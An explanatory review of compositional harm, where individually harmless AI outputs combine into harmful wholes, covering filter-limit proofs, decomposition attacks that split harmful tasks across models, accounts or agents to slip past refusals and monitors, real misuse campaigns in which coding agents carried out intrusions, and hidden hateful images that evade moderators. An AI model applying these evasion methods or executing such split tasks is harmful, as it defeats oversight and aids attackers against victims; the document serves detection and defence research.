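# Detecting harm that arises only from how harmless AI outputs are combined

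## What the problem is and why checking pieces one at a time fails

Compositional harm is harm in a whole that is not in any of its parts. For example, a player in a building game could lay forty blocks on a lawn so that they spell a slur when seen from above. Each block is the same kind of plain cube that other players use for walls and paths. A moderator who checked the blocks one at a time would correctly find nothing wrong with any of them.

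Generative AI produces many such pieces. A coding model can write three unremarkable functions that somebody joins into a program that steals passwords, and a chatbot can give a series of harmless answers that together supply one it would have refused to give. The same terms apply to all these cases. A piece is one unit that a filter could check alone, such as a block, an image layer, a code fragment, a message or an answer. The whole is what the pieces form when somebody combines them. A filter is any automatic check that decides whether content may appear, and its view is the content it receives, which might be one cube, a row of cubes or a picture of the entire lawn.

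Services check pieces one at a time because checking combinations would take far more checks. A shop that sells 1,000 garments for avatars, the figures that represent players, needs 1,000 checks, but the same garments make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026) describes how traditional moderation systems on a large games platform evaluate one object at a time and miss combinations that are objectionable even though the individual items are not. For example, Roblox (2026) pictured two shirts whose letters form a profanity only when an avatar wears both.

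### How a filter decides

Most filters compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Google's lesson *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter sends both to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95, it sends only the first.

OpenAI's moderation service for developers works roughly this way. It accepts text and images, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment or violence, along with an overall flag. In OpenAI's sample result, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The service scores the frame alone because that is what the developer sent. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

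Two rates describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raises either, so neither is very informative without the other. A filter that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but also a false positive rate of 100%. On a big service, even a small false positive rate can block many harmless cases. Roblox handles up to 274 million avatar updates a day, and if nearly all of them are harmless, a false positive rate of 1% would stop up to about 2.7 million harmless updates daily.

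A third measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that the filter scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Local benignness

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) formally defines the situation of the forty blocks. The paper studies a group of AI agents that each write one fragment of a text, which a final agent assembles and runs as a program, but the definition applies equally to the blocks.

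Call the pieces x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. The view v turns a piece into what the filter receives. The assembly C joins all the pieces into the whole. The harm test h returns 1 for something harmful and 0 for something harmless, and it stands for the correct answer, not for the filter's guess. An attack is locally benign for the view v when

h(v(xᵢ)) = 0 for every i from 1 to k, and h(C(x₁, …, xₖ)) = 1.

In words: every piece is harmless in the filter's view, and the whole is harmful.

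Whether an output is locally benign depends on how much the filter receives at once. A slur spelled in blocks across a lawn is locally benign for a filter that receives one block at a time. It may not be for a filter that receives strips of lawn twenty blocks wide, since a single strip could contain a readable word. Any claim that a filter handles such attacks must therefore specify what the filter receives.

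*Distributed Implicit Harm* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition for video. It divides a video into parts, such as successive scenes or picture and sound, and requires that each part be harmless while some combination of two or more parts is harmful. The difference matters in practice because this definition allows the harm to come from two scenes out of ten, with the other eight as filler.

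Much of this depends on suggestion, so Wang and colleagues tested whether h has a stable answer, using 20 people and 144 videos. One group watched whole videos, and a separate group saw only the isolated parts in shuffled order. Where the harm was spread over successive scenes, the first group judged 96% of the harmful videos harmful, and the second group judged 2.5% harmful. For videos collected from social media, the figures were 94% and 6%. The study is small, but the gap is so wide that more viewers would be unlikely to close it.

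*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) offers a more abstract reason to distrust piecewise approval. It models what AI agents can do as a set of capabilities, with rules for how some capabilities lead to others. Suppose that reaching a forbidden capability F requires both A and B. If one agent has A and another has B, neither can reach F alone, but they can together. The paper proves that three capabilities and one such "and" rule are enough for this to happen, and that it cannot happen when every rule has a single precondition. The mathematics is deliberately simple, but it shows that approving each component, however carefully, does not formally guarantee that the combined system is safe.

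### The limit on filters that look at single pieces

A filter that checks pieces one at a time can still catch an attack made of harmless pieces, because a harmless piece can look unusual. In Hu and Wang's tests, such a filter distinguished fragments of hexadecimal code, which do nothing on their own, from ordinary text without error. The filter fails only if the pieces of an attack are also statistically close to the pieces of ordinary traffic.

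The measure of closeness is the total variation distance. It compares two populations of pieces, here the blocks from lawns that spell slurs (attack pieces) and the blocks from all other lawns (ordinary pieces). Suppose that players who write slurs use white a little more than other players do, because white stands out on grass:

| Colour | Share of ordinary pieces | Share of attack pieces | Difference |
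|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Brown | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Green | 20% | 19% | −1 point |
| White | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

The distance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs: (2 + 2 + 1 + 5) / 2 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05. This is also the largest gap that flagging by colour can produce between the share of attack pieces caught and the share of ordinary pieces caught. Flagging every white block produces this gap, since it catches 15% of attack pieces and 10% of ordinary ones. The distance is 0 when the two populations are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

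Hu and Wang call an attack ε-locally indistinguishable when this distance is at most ε at every position in the attack. They then prove that for any filter that looks at one piece at a time,

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance ≤ ε.

Recall here means the share of attack pieces that the filter flags, even though each of those pieces is harmless in itself.

The proof is short. Let φ(o) be the probability that the filter flags a piece that looks like o, and let P(o) and Q(o) be the shares of such pieces among attack pieces and ordinary pieces. Recall is the sum of φ(o)P(o) over everything a piece can look like, and the false positive rate is the sum of φ(o)Q(o). So

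recall − false positive rate = Σ φ(o) · (P(o) − Q(o)).

The terms for looks that are more common in ordinary traffic (grey, brown and green in the table) are negative, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. In the remaining terms, φ(o) is a probability, so replacing it with 1 can also only increase the sum. This leaves the total excess of P over Q, across the looks where P is larger. The shares in each population add up to 100%, so the total excess equals the total shortfall, and each is half the sum of all the absolute differences. The total excess is therefore the distance between P and Q.

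The limit does not depend on the harm test h or on how the filter arrives at φ, so a bigger model or more training data may bring a filter closer to the limit but cannot change it. The limit follows from the statistical condition alone. Local benignness only ensures that the attack is compositional.

With a distance of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 1%, a filter on single pieces catches at most 6% of attack pieces, and usually fewer. In the table, the best rule at that rate is to flag one white block in ten, which catches 1.5%. Reaching 6% would take a rarer and more distinctive feature, such as a colour that makes up 5% of attack pieces and that ordinary players never use.

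The ceiling on AUROC follows from the same inequality. At a false positive rate of u, recall can be no higher than u plus the distance, and never higher than 1. The area under the highest curve that obeys both rules is

1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

where TV is the total variation distance. For 0.05 this gives 0.549, hardly better than guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) had proved the formula for any two populations, in an argument about telling machine-written text from human writing, and worked out how far apart the populations must be for useful detection. Even at a distance of 0.89, no detector can have a recall above 90% together with a false positive rate below 1%.

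This helps in interpreting a vendor's figures. An AUROC above 0.9 on single pieces requires a distance of more than 0.5, so the attack pieces in that test were detectably different from ordinary ones, and a careful attacker's pieces might not be. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't show that the pieces are indistinguishable, because the filter may just be bad.

Checking every piece and rejecting the whole if any piece is flagged catches at most 3 × (1% + 5%) = 18% of three-piece attacks, with the same 1% and 0.05. This is because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The false positive rate for harmless wholes of three pieces also rises to almost 3%, if false alarms on the pieces are independent. Keeping that rate at 1% means lowering the rate for each piece to a third of a percent, which reduces the maximum recall to 16%.

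The formula stops being useful when there are many pieces. For forty blocks it gives 240%, which rules out nothing. But with that many blocks, false alarms become a problem. If each harmless block has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, about a third of harmless forty-block lawns would set off at least one.

The 0.05 is only an illustration. Hu and Wang did not estimate the distance for their own attacks and used AUROC as an indirect sign of it. How close attackers can bring the pieces to ordinary traffic has to be measured, and it varies by type of content. They can probably get very close with blocks, since the same cubes can form a slur or a garden path.

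### What the limit does not cover

The limit does not bind a filter that looks at the whole. Picture a game in which ordinary players lay two tiles of one colour, red-red or blue-blue equally often, and a forbidden sign needs one of each, in either order. In both populations each tile is red half the time, so the distance for single tiles is 0 and a filter that looks at one tile can only guess. For pairs the distance is 1, and a trivial rule catches every sign without a false alarm. Visual cryptography, a technique from 1994, achieves something similar with pictures: it splits an image into transparencies that look like random dots, and the image appears only when somebody stacks them. One sheet from a slur and one sheet from a flower are statistically the same. (A filter could still notice that a user is uploading random dots at all, if other users don't.)

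A filter can also escape the limit by scoring many pieces jointly, even if it ignores how they fit together. In the table, 15% of the blocks on attack lawns are white, compared with 10% on other lawns. Over forty blocks, that means an average of six white blocks rather than four, a difference that chance easily hides. Over 4,000 blocks, it means 600 rather than 400, and chance typically moves those counts by only about twenty. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows more generally that for any two populations that differ at all, the distance between large samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the samples grow. The result assumes independent samples from one source, so the filter must know which pieces belong together. On the lawn, such a filter would detect the extra white blocks but not the word they spell.

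Showing a filter all the pieces together removes the limit imposed by checking them one at a time, but the filter may still miss the harm. In Hu and Wang's code experiments, a filter that received all the fragments but could not decode them blocked none of 50 attacks. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026), which trained a filter to judge several images jointly, reports the opposite error. Its filter sometimes combined innocent details into a harmful story that was not there.

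The ceiling also doesn't help an attacker whose splitting leaves traces. A visible path from a password file to an outgoing message, or an encoding that nobody else uses, makes the distance large, so a filter on single pieces may do very well. But the filter is detecting traces of the splitting, and an attacker who learns this can try to remove them.

### Joined in space, in sequence, or across accounts

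How hard it is to obtain the combined result depends on how the pieces are joined. Some are joined in space, such as blocks arranged on a lawn, shirts worn in layers, or images placed side by side. These pieces all exist at the same time, usually on the same service, so the filter's designer has to gather them and reproduce what a person would see, such as the lawn from above or the shirts on the body.

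Messages in a conversation, steps of an AI agent and scenes of a video are combined in sequence, so the early pieces pass the filter before the whole exists. A monitor, meaning a filter that follows such a sequence as it unfolds, has to keep track of earlier pieces and decide when to act. If it acts early, it can evaluate only part of the sequence, but waiting may let through the last piece needed for harm.

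In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, and can also spread those requests across accounts or models. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an AI agent that hands each request to a different helper agent, so that the goal is revealed only when the helpers' records are combined. Monitoring each helper separately then works no better than filtering single messages. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, point out that innocent users send the same requests, so better classification of the current request alone cannot distinguish them from attackers.

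Memory across accounts helps somewhat. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), it raised recall from 55% to 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.47%, with a hundred harmless conversations for every attack. But an attacker can combine the answers on a private computer, so that the service never holds the combined result.

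## The known ways of combining harmless pieces into something harmful

Whether any filter could see the whole depends on who splits the harmful goal and where the pieces come together.

Usually a person does the splitting, such as a player who decides where each block goes or an attacker who decides what to ask a chatbot next. An attacker can also have a language model do it. In some systems, a planner model routinely breaks requests into steps and hands each step to another agent, so a harmful split can arise without anyone having designed it. In Hu and Wang's experiments, several agents each write a fragment of a program, and a final agent assembles the fragments.

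The service that produced the pieces can check the whole if they are combined within the service, but not if the attacker combines them on their own computer. In an intermediate case, an AI agent working for a company leaves its results in the company's databases and files, so the company can inspect the combined result even when the model's provider sees only separate instructions.

Image generators can produce optical illusions in which a hateful symbol appears only when the viewer steps back. Even a filter that checks the whole image may miss the symbol unless it also checks how the image looks from a distance.

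### Combining models that are each safe

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied a case in which the provider of the best model never sees the whole task. They observed that many malicious tasks have a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is easy but malicious. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, can do the hard part but refuses the malicious one. A weaker model that anyone can download will often do the malicious part but can't do the hard one. An attacker who sends each part to the right model doesn't have to break either model's safety training.

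In Jones and colleagues' formal version, the attacker has a set of models. At each turn, the attacker picks a model and writes a prompt, using everything the models have produced so far. The attacker wins if some output o satisfies r(o) = 1, where r is a test for the desired malicious result, and loses after N failed turns. The attacker's abilities must be limited, because someone who could write the malicious output unaided could have any model copy it out. Jones and colleagues therefore fixed each strategy in advance and ran it automatically.

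Jones and colleagues tried two ways of splitting a malicious task between a frontier model and a weak model. In manual decomposition, a person finds one natural split for a whole class of tasks, in which the frontier model makes an ordinary version of something and the weak model alters it. They used this to produce code with a deliberate security hole (100 programming problems with three possible holes each) and sexually explicit images (300 captions). In automated decomposition, the weak model writes three harmless tasks related to the malicious one, the frontier model solves them, and the weak model uses the solutions as worked examples. They used this for 130 hacking scripts and for tweets meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician.

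There were two comparisons for each combination. One gave a single model the whole task in one prompt. The other let a single model do all the parts of the split task, which separates the effect of splitting from the effect of having two models. These are the success rates for some of the pairs:

| Task and pair of models | Weak model, one prompt | Weak model, split task | Frontier model, one prompt | Both models |
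|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Insecure code: Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Insecure code: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts: Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images, everyday activities: Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 1% | 4% | 0% | 14% |
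| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: same pair | 2% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Explicit images, yoga on a beach: same pair | 0% | 12% | 1% | 54% |

On the code and script tasks, splitting the task helped a weak model working alone little or not at all. The gain came from the frontier model's skill. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the openly stated hacking tasks, while the Mistral and Mixtral models answered 99% of them but usually got them wrong.

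The gain varied a lot with the weak model. Llama 2 70B rose from about 3% to 43% on insecure code, but Mixtral, which already managed 25% alone, gained only six points. The smaller Llama 2 13B reached 4% even with help. A weak model seems to benefit most when it can alter code that it couldn't write itself.

The tweet experiment is much weaker evidence because GPT-4 simulated all of the readers. Combining models improved success by 5% when the tweets targeted one reader and by 33% when they had to work on two at once. GPT-4 also judged the code and the scripts, while the authors labelled the images in shuffled order. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can infer little about current ones from the percentages. But dividing the work this way doesn't depend on those particular models, because it needs only one model that is more capable and another that refuses less often.

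Strictly speaking, this isn't always compositional harm, since the weak model's last output can be harmful by itself. But the attacker runs that model privately, where no filter checks its output. The frontier model's provider receives only ordinary requests, such as programming exercises.

### Splitting an agent's task into routine jobs

An attacker with only one model can split a task too. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, measured how well this works on AI agents that operate office systems, such as a database, a code repository, a file store and a chat service. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks.

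Earlier benchmarks split existing harmful tasks into steps, which can leave a suspicious step. Kothamasu and colleagues built tasks designed to split into steps that each look harmless. They catalogued 335 individually neutral actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. They wrote 101 templates by hand, covering eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Each template is a diagram of abstract steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. A program filled in the steps with suitable actions, one language model rejected unrealistic results, and another, GPT-4o, described the goal of each remaining diagram in plain language. The researchers checked every task themselves.

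The details of a task can make a neutral action suspicious, as when the row being inserted in a table is a backdated entry in an audit log. GPT-4o therefore split each finished task into three to nine instructions, six on average, with the aim that no single instruction would reveal the harm.

Three safety classifiers then judged all 1,522 instructions one at a time and passed between 96.5% and 97.3% of them. Even if every flagged instruction belonged to a different task, a filter that stopped a task at the first flag would have stopped 16% to 21% of the tasks, depending on the classifier.

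Seven models attempted every task in two forms. In one, a single prompt stated the harmful goal openly. In the other, the agent received the instructions one by one, and the researchers cleared the conversation after each to imitate an attacker who uses a new account every time. Only the agent's changes to the office systems carried over. A task counted as completed if it passed all of its checks. About three quarters of the checks inspected the systems by fixed rules, such as whether the database contained a certain row. A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its instructions.

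| Model | Refused, stated openly | Refused, split | Completed, stated openly | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

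Splitting hid the purpose of the tasks, but it also made them easier. GPT-5-mini refused about 88% of the openly stated tasks and completed none of the rest. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused relatively few tasks in any form, still completed twice as many when they were split. As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the open tasks to a small Llama model without its refusal training, which refused none of them but didn't complete any. The rise in completed tasks therefore overstates how much splitting evades safety training, and the fall in refusals is the better measure.

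The two newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed fewer split tasks than the companies' smaller models. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but refusals explain a substantial part of the gap. GPT-5.6-sol's completion rate was 20 points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and about 11 of those points come from its higher refusal rate. Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's, and refusals account for about 8 of those points. This is modest progress, measured in only one run of each larger model.

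How cleanly an attacker splits the task also affects how often models refuse. On MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that splits tasks from older collections, three of the same models refused 7% to 24% of the split tasks, compared with 2% to 6% on DecompBench.

The owner of the office systems is better placed than the model's provider to catch such a split, because the pieces come together in the owner's records. The owner could find the backdated row there no matter how many accounts sent the instructions.

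### One ordinary request that a planner splits

A planner can split a harmful task into harmless steps without anyone designing the split. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026), tested how a planner breaks down a single request that sounds like routine office work. In one scenario, an employee asks for a live feed of customer account data that board members can view on their personal devices. The planner produces three steps: extract the records, reformat them, and publish them to an external dashboard. Each step is routine, but together they send personal data outside the company without the agreement that company policy requires. An employee could make the same request without meaning any harm.

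The main experiment used 14 such requests from finance, information security and human resources. All of them passed a filter on the incoming request, and all 42 of the resulting steps passed the two filters that decided whether a step could go ahead. Ahad and colleagues counted ten of the 14 plans (71%) as policy violations. A weaker planner produced plans for only nine of the requests, and they counted five of those as violations. They conclude that better planners make the problem worse, but with so few plans the evidence is only suggestive.

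Probably not every step was harmless on its own. The two filters do general content moderation and don't check against the company's data policy. When a language model scored single steps against that policy, the worst step reached 4 out of 5, the threshold for counting a whole plan as a violation, in 12 of the 14 scenarios. Some of these plans might therefore have failed a step-by-step check by a filter that applied the policy.

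The proposed remedy is to check the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model receives all the steps and must name the policy clause that they would break together. It flagged all ten confirmed violations and none of eight harmless plans, and was uncertain about the other four plans. However, a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if this same model flagged it, so the perfect detection score was guaranteed and does not measure recall. Zero false alarms in eight harmless plans is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false positive rate of up to about 31%.

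A set of fixed rules provides better evidence. The rules trace how data move through the plan, for example from a bulk retrieval to an external destination, and are not used to define a violation. They fired on 12 of the 14 harmful plans and on none of the eight harmless ones. They also did not fire on any step checked on its own, which supports checking the plan as a whole. But Ahad and colleagues wrote the rules for the same four kinds of violation in their scenarios, so the rules may do worse on other kinds.

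### What real attackers have done

Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from AI companies' reports on the accounts they ban and from logs left on attackers' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) documents the best-known case, in which attackers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Fortune (2025) reported that it aimed at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers gave Claude small tasks that seemed innocent and, according to Anthropic, withheld the context that would have revealed their purpose. They also told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, so it isn't clear how much splitting up the work contributed.

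Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an analysis of attackers' prompt logs in August 2026. Talos found that spreading risky work over several sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards, as was simply claiming to own the target. It didn't measure how often each method worked.

The clearest example in those logs is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran intrusions without human supervision. Its operators divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written playbooks, and no agent was given the whole objective. Talos found a series of successful compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that the models had resisted. The operators also phrased instructions in neutral language, which probably helped prevent resistance.

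In another log, the harm became visible only late in the conversation. The user said he wanted to test the defences of his home network, and the model built him software for flooding a target with traffic. The model began to object when the conversation turned to the large number of Android televisions under his control, but by then he had a basic working version.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated. In one Chinese-speaking group, a lead agent divided reconnaissance and work inside breached networks among many subagents. Dividing work this way also gets it done quickly, so it doesn't prove that the group intended to evade filters. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that how attackers orchestrate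 the work, rather than their technical skill, now distinguishes the most dangerous ones.

There is less evidence of attackers splitting a task across accounts. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection, but he was producing fake news, which a filter could have found in any single account. The case shows that an attacker can easily obtain many accounts.

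The closest case in these reports to the method of Jones and colleagues is an attacker in the Talos logs who switched to an uncensored model after meeting refusals. The uncensored model then did the work itself, so the attacker replaced one model with another rather than combining them. Planners that break a policy by splitting an ordinary request have so far appeared only in experiments.

The table gives, for each form, the least that a filter would have to receive for the harm to be present in its view.

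| Form | Who splits | Where the pieces come together | Smallest view in which the harm is visible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, garments or images placed together | A user | Inside the service | The arrangement as another user would see it | Roblox describes it as a moderation problem |
| Illusion within one picture | A user with an image generator | In the picture | The whole picture, reduced or blurred | Experiments |
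| Steps in one conversation | A user | In the conversation | The conversation up to the revealing step | Real misuse (Talos) |
| Agent's task split over sessions or files | A user, or a model working for one | In files or office systems | The linked sessions, or the changed files and records | Real misuse (Talos); DecompBench |
| Harmless-looking task split over accounts | A user, or a model working for one | In office systems or on the attacker's computer | The linked accounts, or the combined result | Experiments; real attackers do rotate accounts |
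| Strong model combined with a weak one | A person or the weak model | On the attacker's computer | The weak model's final output, which the strong model's provider never receives | Experiments (Jones and colleagues) |
| Ordinary request to a planner | The planner | Inside the company's system | The whole plan together with the company's policy | Experiments (Ahad and colleagues) |
| Operation divided among an attacker's agents | The attacker or a lead agent | In the attacker's framework and the victim's network | The combined records of the agents | Real misuse (Talos, Anthropic) |
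| Program written in fragments by several agents | The attacker | At the agent that assembles the program | The assembled and decoded program | Experiments (Hu and Wang) |

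## Pictures and page layouts

A filter that receives a whole picture can still miss a harmful arrangement in it. In a well-known AI-generated picture of smartly dressed people on a busy street at night, the clothing forms the word "OBEY", which is visible from a distance but not up close. Harmless parts can also become harmful together when someone arranges punctuation marks into letters, puts a harmless caption on a harmless photo, or lays out the buttons on a web page to manipulate users.

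### Hateful messages hidden in scenery

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, measured how often moderation systems detect such pictures when the hidden message is hateful. They collected 62 messages, of which 23 were slurs or slogans and 39 were images of symbols such as the swastika. They combined each message with 30 descriptions of harmless scenes, such as a forest or a desert, to make 1,860 pictures. For each picture, an image generator drew the scene while an add-on called ControlNet pushed its light and dark areas towards the shape of the message. The researchers had switched off the generator's safety checker, which would have blocked 3% of the pictures.

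Three members of the research team judged every picture, and the majority decided. They first looked at the original and noted whether they could see one of the messages immediately. If they couldn't, they looked at blurred and reduced copies. They saw the message at once in 1,031 pictures and only after looking at the copies in another 540, which makes 1,571 hateful illusions, or 84.5% of the total. In the other 289 pictures, the message was incomplete or unreadable. The three agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but they knew which messages to look for, so a casual viewer would probably notice fewer at first glance.

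Qu and colleagues gave the 1,571 illusions to six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also accept images. They asked each VLM whether the picture contained anything hateful, in three wordings, two of which told it to look for hidden patterns. Every picture was hateful, so the share that a model flagged is its recall. These are the results for the classifiers and four of the VLMs:

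| Model | Slurs, shown plainly | Symbols, shown plainly | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 (open-source classifier) | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft multimodal moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft image moderation | 0% | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
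| OpenAI moderation | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4V | 82.6% | 53.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 73.9% | 82.1% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Most of the commercial classifiers also missed the plain messages, so their low scores on the illusions are weak evidence that embedding a message in a scene hides it. Models such as Gemini 2 and Q16 provide better evidence, because they usually recognised a message on its own but missed it in a scene. GPT-4o scored perfectly on the plain messages partly because the researchers had used it to discard candidates that it didn't consider hateful.

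GPT-4o and Q16 missed most of the slurs, even those that the annotators saw at once. GPT-4o flagged 5.3% of these and 0.2% of the faint ones, while Q16 flagged 23.4% and 19.1%. The small difference for Q16 suggests that it flagged some images because of their scenery. Prompting the VLMs to imagine, step by step, blurring and shrinking the images raised their best result only to about 10%.

The models also failed on harmless illusions. When Qu and colleagues hid single digits in 260 pictures and asked the models what was there, the best VLM identified 9.5% of the digits. The main problem therefore can't be a lack of knowledge about hate symbols.

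Two remedies helped. Blurring the picture and then stretching its contrast raised GPT-4o's recall from 3% to 70% and Q16's from 21% to 82%. Qu and colleagues tested this only on hateful pictures, so its false positive rate is unknown. They also trained a classifier on about 3,000 illusions, half with harmless shapes such as digits and apples. The best version had a recall of 94.7%, and 93.1% of the pictures it flagged were hateful, which implies a false positive rate of about 7% on harmless illusions. The collection had only 62 messages, so most of those in the test had probably also appeared in training, and the classifier might miss new symbols much more often.

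### Why the models miss the pattern

A VLM starts with a vision encoder, which cuts the picture into small patches and turns them into numbers for the language model. Many of the systems in Qu and colleagues' test use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained on 400 million web images and their captions. A caption for the street scene would mention people and lights, so this training did little to teach CLIP to represent a large, faint shape behind them. Illusions of this kind were also very rare when CLIP's developers collected the data. Consistent with this, CLIP's numbers grouped the hateful illusions by scenery, regardless of their hidden message.

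*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific explanation, that fine detail in the background draws the encoder's attention away from the hidden shape. In plain pictures of characters, nearly all the regions CLIP weighted most lay on the characters, compared with 59.6% in illusions. Removing fine detail while keeping the broad areas of light and dark raised the share to 73.7%, and also shrinking the picture raised it to 88.3%. This is better evidence than a correlation because the hidden characters stayed the same and only the treatment of the picture changed.

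The explanation also accounts for an odd result about size and resolution. On backgrounds of visual noise, Gemini 2.5 Pro read 74.4% of small hidden characters but only 1.7% of large ones. A small character probably fits into a few patches, while the strokes of a large one cross many patches full of unrelated detail. A higher resolution adds more such patches.

*Position* (2025) interprets similar near-zero scores more pessimistically, concluding that current designs are fundamentally unable to reason about pixels. If so, giving the same model a smaller copy of the picture shouldn't help much.

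### Shrinking and blurring the picture first

Shrinking the pictures greatly improved detection in the first tests. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures with hidden words or objects and showed them to 11 VLMs. When asked directly, no model found more than 5.4% of either kind, and none found more than 10.7% even when the question contained the right answer. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the same models found between 91% and 100%. Changing only brightness and contrast almost always failed, which makes sense if fine detail is the obstacle.

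Those pictures were fairly easy, since Li and colleagues had kept the hidden content strong enough for people to see. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, repeated the test with a small VLM, and shrinking the images lowered its score from 17.0% to 2.7%, apparently because they retained too little detail. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) used 1,076 images from a working moderation system, and shrinking them helped every off-the-shelf model recover only part of the hidden text. In some examples, GPT, Gemini and Claude all found no text in either the original or the reduced copy. Pointing the model to the right region made the letters much easier to identify, so a filter should probably enlarge suspicious regions as well as shrink the whole image.

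A single reduction also works only for some sizes of hidden content. Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the original picture together with one or more copies that they had blurred and shrunk to different degrees. This is the share of hidden characters that it read:

| Copies added to the original | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest reduction only | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
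| Middle reduction only | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Mildest reduction only | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| All three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

With all three copies, GPT-5.2 improved from 3.3% to 50.2% on realistic scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5.2% to 56.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 3.5% to 41.9%. Ten human participants scored 99%. So the remedy works, but these three 2025 models still missed around half of what people could read. The original also has to stay among the inputs. Qwen's score on one general test of image understanding fell from 71% to 25.5% without it, but only to 68% with it.

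None of these figures involve false alarms. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured them by asking a VLM to name the hidden animal or object, or to answer "none". It compared three existing methods with its own, a small network that tries to reconstruct the template the generator worked from. The hidden outlines in this test were very faint.

| Method | Faint outlines named correctly | Ordinary photos with a false report | Similar generated scenes with a false report | Time per picture |
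|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to 40 pixels | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 84 ms |
| Original and three reduced copies | 3.9% | 9.0% | 0.4% | 374 ms |
| Vote over seven different views | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1,126 ms |
| Template reconstruction | 36.3% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 146 ms |

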